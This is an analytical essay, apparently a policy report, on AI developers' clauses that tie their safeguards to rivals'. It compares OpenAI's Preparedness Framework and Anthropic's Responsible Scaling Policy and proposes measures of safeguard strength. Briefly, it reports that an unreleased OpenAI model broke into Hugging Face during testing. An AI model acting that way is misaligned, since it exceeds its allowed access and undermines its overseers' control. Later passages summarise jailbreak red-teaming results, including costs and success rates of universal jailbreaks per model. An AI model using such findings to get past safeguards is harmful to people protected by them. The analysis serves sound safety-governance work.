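# Matching a rival AI developer's safeguards instead of dropping one's own

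## Why a developer would tie its safeguards to a rival's

A competitor-conditional clause is a passage in an AI company's safety policy that makes the company's safeguards depend on what a rival does. Such a clause typically lets the company protect its model less than it had promised if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities and protects it poorly. Safeguards are any measures that lower the chance of severe harm from a model, including refusals and filters, limits on access, monitoring of use, checks against a model acting in ways its developer did not intend, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

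This reasoning is common among the large developers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen organisations with a published safety policy. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to rivals' models when judging the risk of their own.

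### From a capability to a required safeguard

A safety framework, as the term is used here, is a developer's published policy setting out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Developers also use names such as "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework". The research group METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them that year. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Many of their measures are voluntary, though Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the frameworks have served as a foundation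 for law in California, New York and the European Union.

A framework is built around capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do that would make severe harm markedly more likely. Biological weapons are the standard example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process without a human. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

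Before releasing a new model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, to find out what the model could do for someone who had got past the refusals. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must secure the weights and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. The case for those safeguards can rest on claims that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they get far, or that the people with access are unlikely to misuse the model. The committee judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the model has crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good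 enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use such weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for these models are filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, continual testing for ways around the filters, and security controls. Someone using a chatbot would still need a laboratory and materials to make a weapon, a physical barrier that OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes as real but not absolute.

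Thresholds do sometimes constrain developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, so the 2025 text may soon be replaced.

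### Absolute and marginal risk

Rivals become relevant when a developer chooses to measure marginal risk rather than absolute risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk from a developer's model, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what already exists because of other models and tools. According to Williams and colleagues, developers like the marginal measure partly because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate the absolute risk, but a comparison is often possible.

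A marginal risk figure means little without its baseline. OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed whatever rivals release. If the baseline is instead the most dangerous model now on the market, it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. A competitor-conditional clause depends on this moving kind of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates the two kinds and reports that developers are inconsistent about specifying which one they use.

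A moving baseline gives a developer a case for relaxing its safeguards. Suppose two models could help equally well with a biological weapon. One developer has trained its model to refuse, screens conversations and watches for suspicious accounts, while the other has done little. A would-be attacker whom the careful developer turns away can use the rival's model instead. The careful developer's safeguards then delay the attacker only briefly, and they prevent much less harm than they did before the rival's release.

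The safeguards cost just as much as before, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. These safeguards applied to research inside the company, and no rival's conduct prompted them, so they show only that safeguards can be expensive. Safeguards can also lose customers to the rival. The abilities that could help a weapon-maker are largely the ones that help an honest biologist, so a cautious filter will turn away some honest biologists.

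Williams and colleagues noted in 2025 that no framework openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards. Anthropic has since come close to giving that reason. It argues in its 2026 policy that if one developer paused to build protections while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, a developer that holds out alone loses influence over how the technology turns out as well as revenue. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, but a company that expected this to make up for all its losses would not need a clause tying its safeguards to a rival's.

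The argument holds only if an attacker knows that the model with weaker safeguards exists and can do the job, and can switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues question both conditions. People may simply use the best-known product, and an openly downloadable model can be awkward to run for someone used to a website. The argument also requires that the two models be no more dangerous together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

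The argument is even weaker for harms other than deliberate misuse. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, and a rival's bad advice doesn't make one's own harmless. Similarly, two carelessly guarded models that each have a 1% chance of escaping their developers' control can together pose about double the risk of one. So a rival's carelessness can remove some of the value of safeguards against misuse, perhaps most of it in an unlucky case, while leaving other safeguards nearly as useful. That supports lowering particular safeguards by some amount, but it is a poor argument for dropping them all.

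### One developer's cut as the next one's excuse

The opposite worry is that once the first developer relaxes its safeguards, its model becomes part of the baseline for everyone else. A third developer that had been holding firm can then make the same argument with better evidence, because there are now two weakly protected models instead of one. Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow version of this process. In the fast version, a single company abandons the norm and the others immediately cut their safeguards to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible developer in effect sets the industry's standard. In the slow version, each company makes a small cut that looks harmless by itself, and nobody tracks the total.

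The slow version can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the result, in which every model appears incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month. The total goes up by about 10%, and each company can truthfully say that its own share was small. A single company can also get a large increase in risk past a marginal test by splitting it into small steps.

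This reasoning would seem odd in other industries. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison is a little unfair, since passengers on a safe airline stay safe however badly another one flies, while a biological attack hurts people who never used either model. But aviation has a regulator that can stop the unsafe competitor, whereas AI developers mostly have to rely on each other. Williams and Freund broadly accept Anthropic's account of the competitive problem, but worry that other companies will treat its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed shared safety standards for the industry. If every developer kept such standards, these clauses would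 be unnecessary, but until the standards exist, a developer still has to decide what to do when a rival falls short.

### Four responses to the same rival

Safeguard level here means the share of serious misuse attempts that a developer's safeguards stop, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In a hypothetical case, a developer's own level, *s*, is 0.90, and a rival with an equally capable model has a level, *r*, of 0.60. Out of 100 serious attempts on each model, 10 would get past the developer's safeguards and 40 would get past the rival's.

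The developer could do nothing and stay at 0.90. It could practise proportional matching, which lets its safeguards fall only to the level the rival actually maintains, here 0.60. It could match but keep a margin, *m*, the amount by which it must stay more protective than the rival. With a margin of 0.05, the lowest permitted level is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Or its clause could allow wholesale relaxation, under which the safeguard requirement lapses once the rival has fallen short, and the lowest permitted level is 0.

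| Response | Lowest permitted level | Attempts in 100 that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 10 |
| Matching with a margin of 0.05 | 0.65 | 35 |
| Exact matching | 0.60 | 40 |
| Wholesale relaxation | 0 | 100 |

These are minimum requirements, and a developer whose requirement has lapsed may well keep some safeguards anyway, for its reputation or out of conscience, though the clause no longer obliges it to. Even the most cautious kind of matching can allow safeguards to weaken considerably. A margin of 0.05 keeps the developer's safeguards stronger than its rival's, but the number of attempts that get through can still rise from 10 to 35.

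Wholesale relaxation and matching differ most when the rival has barely fallen short. Suppose the rival's level were 0.88. Exact matching would then permit a drop of 0.02. Matching with the margin would permit none, because 0.88 + 0.05 is 0.93, which is above the developer's current level. Wholesale relaxation would still permit a drop to 0, so a small lapse by the rival, or a small error in estimating its level, would release the developer from all its safeguards.

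The safeguard level is a fairly drastic simplification, though it is good enough to show how the rules differ. It counts a clumsy question from a teenager and a month of patient work by a trained microbiologist as one attempt each, if both are serious. A filter that stops 90 attempts in 100 may do badly against one person who tries 100 times. Theft of the weights fits the scale awkwardly, and a model that misbehaves on its own does not fit it at all, because no user is attempting anything. The level also describes what happens on one company's model rather than the harm done in the world. Some of the 25 extra attempts that succeed under matching with a margin would have succeeded on the rival's model anyway.

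Anyone writing or judging a competitor-conditional clause does best to start with the existing commitment, because its wording determines which of the four responses are available. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires the company to keep its safeguards above the rival's. The next step is to choose a measure that makes the two companies' safeguards comparable, then estimate the rival's level on it, which an outsider can do only with some error. From that estimate, one can calculate how far the developer's own safeguards may fall. The answer then needs to be tested against incentives, since a cut that does little harm today may encourage the next company to make its own. The last step is to set how quickly the safeguards go back up once the rival has improved its own.

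## What published commitments permit and require

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, but their clauses for preventing one are nearly opposite. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's lapse, to a level just above the rival's. Anthropic's clause requires it to meet a high standard of safety or keep up with its competitors, but only in the situations the clause lists. It does not permit Anthropic to lower its safeguards.

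### What sets off OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 ("Marginal risk") of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cases where another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and meets three conditions, it may, but need not, adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area.

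This trigger is broader than it first looks. It would cover a poorly protected model that a rival uses only internally, although attackers could not switch to that model unless they stole it. The rival's model also doesn't have to be as capable as OpenAI's. On the wording alone, a weakly guarded High model could set off an adjustment for an OpenAI model at Critical, though the three conditions would probably stop the worst cases of this sort.

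The trigger also depends on comparing the rival's safeguards with OpenAI's commitments, some of which are much easier to compare than others. For the security of High models, OpenAI lists practices it will require, such as strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock incident response staff, and independent audits. An outsider could at least ask whether a rival does the same. For misuse, OpenAI mostly commits to an outcome, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives examples of suitable safeguards but warns that the list is not definitive. OpenAI would therefore have to judge whether a rival's quite different mix of refusals, monitoring and customer checks reduces risk as much as its own, and it has not defined "comparable" for this comparison. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, made a related complaint about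 the misuse safeguards, approving of their general direction but finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

The limit to one capability area is more useful. The three areas OpenAI tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a rival guards its model's hacking abilities badly, that gives OpenAI no grounds for relaxing its biological safeguards. The limit should also protect the security of some models' weights. All High models need the same standard of security, so a model that is High in both biology and cybersecurity would still need it if a rival lapsed in only one of those areas. But the limit doesn't separate risks within an area. Biological and chemical weapons form a single area, so on a plain reading a rival's poor protection against chemical weapons could let OpenAI loosen its safeguards against biological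 weapons, even though it considers those potentially more severe.

Section 4.3 does not cover harms outside the three areas. The 2025 version removed persuasion from the framework, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, and it relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a society-wide response could not deal with persuasion at the old Critical level. If OpenAI weakened its protections against mass manipulation because a rival had done so, the *Preparedness Framework* would not require it to acknowledge the change or to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

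### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if it assesses that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition could be strict. In the earlier example, a developer with a safeguard level of 0.90 faces a rival at 0.60. If the developer lowers its level to 0.61, 39 serious attempts in 100 get through on its model instead of 10. If nearly all of the 29 extra attackers would have succeeded with the rival's model anyway, overall risk has barely changed. If many of them would have given up, or had never heard of the rival, risk may have risen a lot, and the developer would have to stop cutting well above the rival's level. But OpenAI makes this assessment itself, has given no number for "meaningfully", and has set no limit on the total effect of several adjustments that are each too small to matter.

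OpenAI must also "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment", so it can't reduce its safeguards in secret. But it doesn't have to name the rival, publish its evidence against the rival or reveal how much it has reduced its own safeguards, so a sentence in a blog post might meet the requirement.

The remaining condition is what makes this a matching clause. OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and provide evidence that they are. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the 2025 version, repeated the promise to stay more protective. In the terms used earlier, this is matching with a margin, but any margin above zero is enough. If the rival is at 0.60, a level of 0.601 complies. But if OpenAI's estimate of the rival could be wrong by 0.05, the rival's true level might be 0.65, and OpenAI would have dropped below its rival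 while believing it had kept its promise.

It is also unclear whether "more protective" applies to the safeguards as a whole or to each one separately. A company with better filters but worse identity checks than its rival could meet the first standard but not the second. OpenAI does not specify who should receive the validating information. The condition refers to a single other developer, so if one careless rival were at 0.60 and another at 0.30, it would be unclear which of them OpenAI had to beat.

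Section 4.3 does not expressly require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the rival improves. The word "keep" may imply part of such a duty. If the rival's safeguards rise from 0.60 to 0.80, OpenAI must presumably raise its own above 0.80 to keep them more protective. But the section sets no deadline for this and does not clearly require OpenAI to return to 0.90. If the rival withdrew its model, OpenAI would have no level to stay above and could arguably leave the adjustment in place.

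One person at OpenAI can make the whole decision. OpenAI defines its leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and that person appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and may decide without them. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but section 4.3 does not require the board's prior approval or any outside review.

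### A quieter route through section 4.2

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group bases that judgement partly on the "baseline risk from other deployments", so it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the capability thresholds and "any public evidence" of the safeguards on them. Section 4.2 includes none of section 4.3's conditions, so OpenAI does not have to confirm the rival's failings rigorously or stay more protective than the rival.

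Suppose the group is reviewing a new High model whose safeguards would once have looked too weak, and a badly protected rival is already on sale. The group could reason that the new model adds little to the existing danger and so find its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI could then maintain that section 4.3 never applied, because the group had not adjusted any requirement. A fairer reading is that section 4.3, as the more specific passage, governs every case in which a rival's poor safeguards would change the result. OpenAI may well have intended that, since the section's conditions would otherwise be easy to avoid, but the framework does not settle the matter.

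OpenAI's commitment to publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with any other decisive context, provides some check on this route. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, but a decisive appeal to a rival's model should eventually become public. Because biological capability is measured against a fixed 2021 baseline, a model does not lose its High label when rival models become dangerous. It is strange, then, that the safeguards the label calls for can be reduced for that same reason.

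### Anthropic stops promising alone

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, tied its safeguards to the capabilities of its own models. According to Williams and Freund, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one needed, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now says those commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

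Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic split its commitments into plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. How much this changes depends on the capability. For models that could help someone with basic training make a known kind of biological or chemical weapon, the plans and recommendations are nearly the same. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections or better ones, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. For models that could automate AI research, they differ widely. The recommendations call for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are security research projects, comprehensive logging of its AI development,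 systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and published reports. It adds that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

Taken at face value, the plan for known biological weapons is stricter than OpenAI's clause. If Anthropic will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", it may not go below its present level because a rival is at 0.60. However, Anthropic explains in a footnote that the list of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and related documents, which weakens this reading. One of those documents is a roadmap of goals that Anthropic expressly declines to call hard commitments. Another is its regular Risk Report, which describes its safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with that description or report noteworthy departures, and says it "should make a strong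 attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This restrains Anthropic from cutting safeguards, but much less than a fixed minimum would.

### Duties that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy sets out the company's commitments related to competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.1, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

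In the first scenario, Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic's duty to delay ends when a competitor catches up, however good or bad the competitor's safeguards are. This is close to wholesale relaxation, because the commitment sets no minimum standard, at the competitor's level or any other. Anthropic also needs "clear evidence" of its lead for the duty to apply, but only has to stop believing in that lead for the duty to end. A company nervous about its rivals could stop believing in its lead quite early and in good faith.

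Another duty applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to have them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay development and deployment until it does. This is the most demanding promise in the appendix, but it applies only if all of these competitors meet the standard. If three competitors have such models and two are extremely careful, the duty doesn't apply if the third is careless. Anthropic may then do less to reduce risk than the two careful competitors, and nothing in the appendix stops it from doing less than the careless one.

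The last scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", can apply when only one competitor has a better protection, and it is not limited to highly capable models. If there is strong evidence that a competitor's protection is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match or beat it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. An effective new filter should therefore spread from one company to the other if it is cheap, but not necessarily if it is expensive, even if it is much more effective.

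The commitments in Anthropic's appendix are weakest when Anthropic shares the frontier with one careless competitor, which is the situation section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework addresses. In that case, Anthropic has neither the duty to delay that it would have as leader nor a duty to match the careful companies. Anthropic concedes that these commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited" and that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. It also stresses that it remains free to hold back a model in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

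| Passage | Trigger | How far down | Margin | Scope | Duty to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | To just above the rival, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Any amount above zero | One capability area | None stated; must stay above the rival |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Other companies deploy models past a threshold | No floor tied to the rival, but safeguards must still sufficiently minimise risk | None | The deployment under review | None stated |
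| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic loses its significant lead | The duty to delay ends | None | Highly capable models | Only if the lead returns |
| Anthropic, careful competitors | All relevant competitors can argue strongly that risk is contained | Not downwards; Anthropic must meet or exceed their level | None; equality is enough | Highly capable models | Applies whenever all are careful |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | One competitor has a better and affordable protection | Not downwards; Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it | None; equality is enough | The protection in question | Not applicable |

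### Disclosure and approval at Anthropic

Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's floor, but it must explain itself in much more detail than OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment requires. If Anthropic decides that the industry's systems impose a high absolute level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

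Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic itself decides when a partial role has become a major one, and managers in a hurry would have an obvious reason to call it partial. Still, Anthropic's chief executive must persuade both bodies before openly relying on a rival's carelessness, a requirement OpenAI's chief executive does not face.

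External review is less certain. Anthropic requires it only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Version 3.2 improved on this somewhat. It lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to the policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were on the Centre for the Governance of AI's list of companies that take rivals' models into account, but they may not have clauses like OpenAI's. A company can include rivals in its baseline, as OpenAI does in section 4.2, without publishing a trigger, a minimum level or a duty to announce changes. xAI was not on the list, but the Centre said there were at least six such companies, so the omission is weak evidence about xAI's policy. Anyone comparing these companies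 with OpenAI would need to check their current frameworks for a minimum level tied to the rival, because a mention of marginal risk alone does not provide one.

### Which texts are in force

Anthropic revises its policy often. Version 3.0 in February 2026 was followed by 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May. Anthropic mentions no change to the three scenarios in its summaries of these updates. After readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, an April update added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anyone borrowing wording from version 3.1 should first compare it with the July text.

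OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The two documents overlap, though the *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices the law does not require. The overlap limits what section 4.3 can do, because a company can relax its own policy after a rival's lapse but cannot excuse itself from a legal duty.

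On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, building on and extending beyond the current version, to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. The announcement did not mention section 4.3. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the need to prepare "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". This shows that the company has other developers in mind, but not what it plans to do with the clause. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Section 4.3 therefore appears to remain in force, though the rewrite could keep, tighten or remove it.

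OpenAI's stated intentions about the timing deserve limited weight. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity in 2026, apparently before OpenAI had finished the update.

Astra is also the best available test of whether OpenAI uses its clause, because the company had strong reasons to seek relief from its own requirements: its most dangerous model yet, an expensive delay and strong competitors. It does not seem to have used the clause. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of Astra's own safeguards. For instance, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, also compared Astra with Sol and did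 not cite rivals' safeguards. This is good evidence about one release but weaker evidence about section 4.2, because a rival's deployments could have influenced the Safety Advisory Group without appearing in a public summary.

Anthropic changed its policy before the competitive situation it fears had occurred. Its February and April texts both state that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

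Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The obvious complaint is that Anthropic gave up its most valuable promise, which was to pause regardless of what others did. Rivals and governments can rely much less on a commitment that depends on what rivals do.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the new version of Anthropic's policy to readers who might be upset by it. It argues that people had come to see the old policy as binding, but that it was never fully so. Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

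The reply is partly right, but a power to revise a promise differs from a promise that lapses automatically. To revise its policy, Anthropic needs its board's approval, must consult the Trust, and must publish the new text with a record of the changes, so everyone can see that it has gone back on something. The leader's duty to delay, by contrast, ends when Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, without a vote or new text. The approval rules for marginal risk make up for some of this, since the board and the Trust must still agree if a rival's conduct plays a major part in the decision. But they approve a report on the risks, and need not set a minimum level for Anthropic's safeguards.

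None of this answers Williams and Freund's worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse, though OpenAI's clause at least tries to. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards could do less to reduce risk if a rival released a dangerous system, and that its duty to stay more protective than the rival would avoid a race to the bottom. This defence depends on comparing the two companies, but OpenAI has yet to publish a way of telling which is more protective.

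## Choosing a measure of comparable safeguards

Before a developer can claim to be more protective than a rival, it has to decide what to compare. It could compare the controls each company has in place, how well those controls perform in tests, or how much risk remains despite them. The choice matters because a developer will put its effort into whatever is being measured.

### Controls, performance and remaining risk

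A list of controls is the easiest thing to compare, because outsiders can often find out whether a company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, screens conversations and bans abusive accounts. But most large developers would pass such a comparison. METR found the same broad elements in the policies of twelve developers, including information security, safeguards on deployment and accountability. Under a clause that only counts controls, a company would get full credit for a filter that works poorly.

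Suppose two developers have identical lists of safeguards. Each trains its model to refuse and runs a filter on whatever gets past the refusals. At the first company, refusals stop 50 of every 100 serious attempts and the filter catches 80% of the other 50, so 10 get through. At the second, refusals stop 30 and the filter catches only 20% of the other 70, so 56 get through. Their safeguard levels, measured as the share of serious attempts stopped, are 0.90 and 0.44.

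Gaps like this are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying them, and a list of controls doesn't show that effort. A model's capability is also a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards, since it accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

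Performance tests give credit for results, and OpenAI already pairs most of the safeguards in its framework with possible tests. But the tests have to include attempts to get round the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes a model's response to ordinary or openly harmful requests from its robustness under attack. A model can do well on the first by refusing blunt requests, yet comply when the same requests are thinly disguised. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's code for AI developers, also ask testers to consider how likely a safeguard's effectiveness is to change. This is useful because attackers keep learning, so an earlier score may be out of date.

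Remaining risk is closest to what people care about, but it is also the easiest of the three to dispute, because it depends on how many attackers exist and what they would do if a model refused to help them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. A company that wants a particular answer will usually find assumptions that produce it. Remaining risk can also be low for reasons other than safeguards. A developer with a weak model and few customers poses little risk, however careless it is.

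Tested performance is therefore the best basis for comparing two companies' safeguards. Remaining risk still matters as a separate condition, like OpenAI's rule that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk. Comparing lists of controls is a fallback for safeguards that nobody can test well.

### Resistance to misuse

The best measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute described two tests in which experts posed as attackers seeking help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. The experts broke the first model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and a new technique, roughly 40 times the effort. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had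 tested, so measuring only whether experts could break a model would not have distinguished these two.

Hours of effort are hard to convert into the safeguard level used in the worked examples. A seven-hour obstacle stops everyone who would give up sooner, but nobody knows how many people that is. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, but a novice could also copy an expert's method. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker needs almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness, so the measure should include the developer's patching time as well as the expert's hours.

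The amount of money needed to break a model's safeguards is a good alternative measure. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same tests on four models in July 2026. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations designed by experts, in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates this cost at more than $14,000 for the two strongest models.

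| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | With expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A model that scores zero in this table may still be insecure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and these are often more powerful. They also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts did. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, that jailbreak drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, but the testers also used different methods. A developer that compared its own score from one testing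 team with a rival's score from another could easily misjudge which model has stronger safeguards, so the same team should test both models in the same way.

The areas also need separate scores. When xAI moved from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found in biology with expert guidance fell from ten to zero, while the other four areas stayed about the same or got worse. OpenAI's framework groups biological and chemical weapons together, and a single score for both would have mixed a real improvement in biology with a remaining weakness in chemistry.

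The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, covers many more models, with 54 on each of its two tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Both tests measure the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, which is close to the measure in the worked examples, the share of attempts that get through. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical misuse and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%, so a single attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Neon. But a determined attacker will try more than once. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 44% of the time against Neon and 13% against Astra. With a hundred attempts, those figures would be about 99.7% and 76%. A clause that uses this measure has to specify the number of attempts, because the relative gap between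 two companies shrinks as attackers make more of them.

Not every jailbreak deserves the same weight, either. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity rating. It would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If testers adopted it, a company could no longer point to a rival's long list of trivial jailbreaks as proof of a serious shortfall.

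### Monitoring and access

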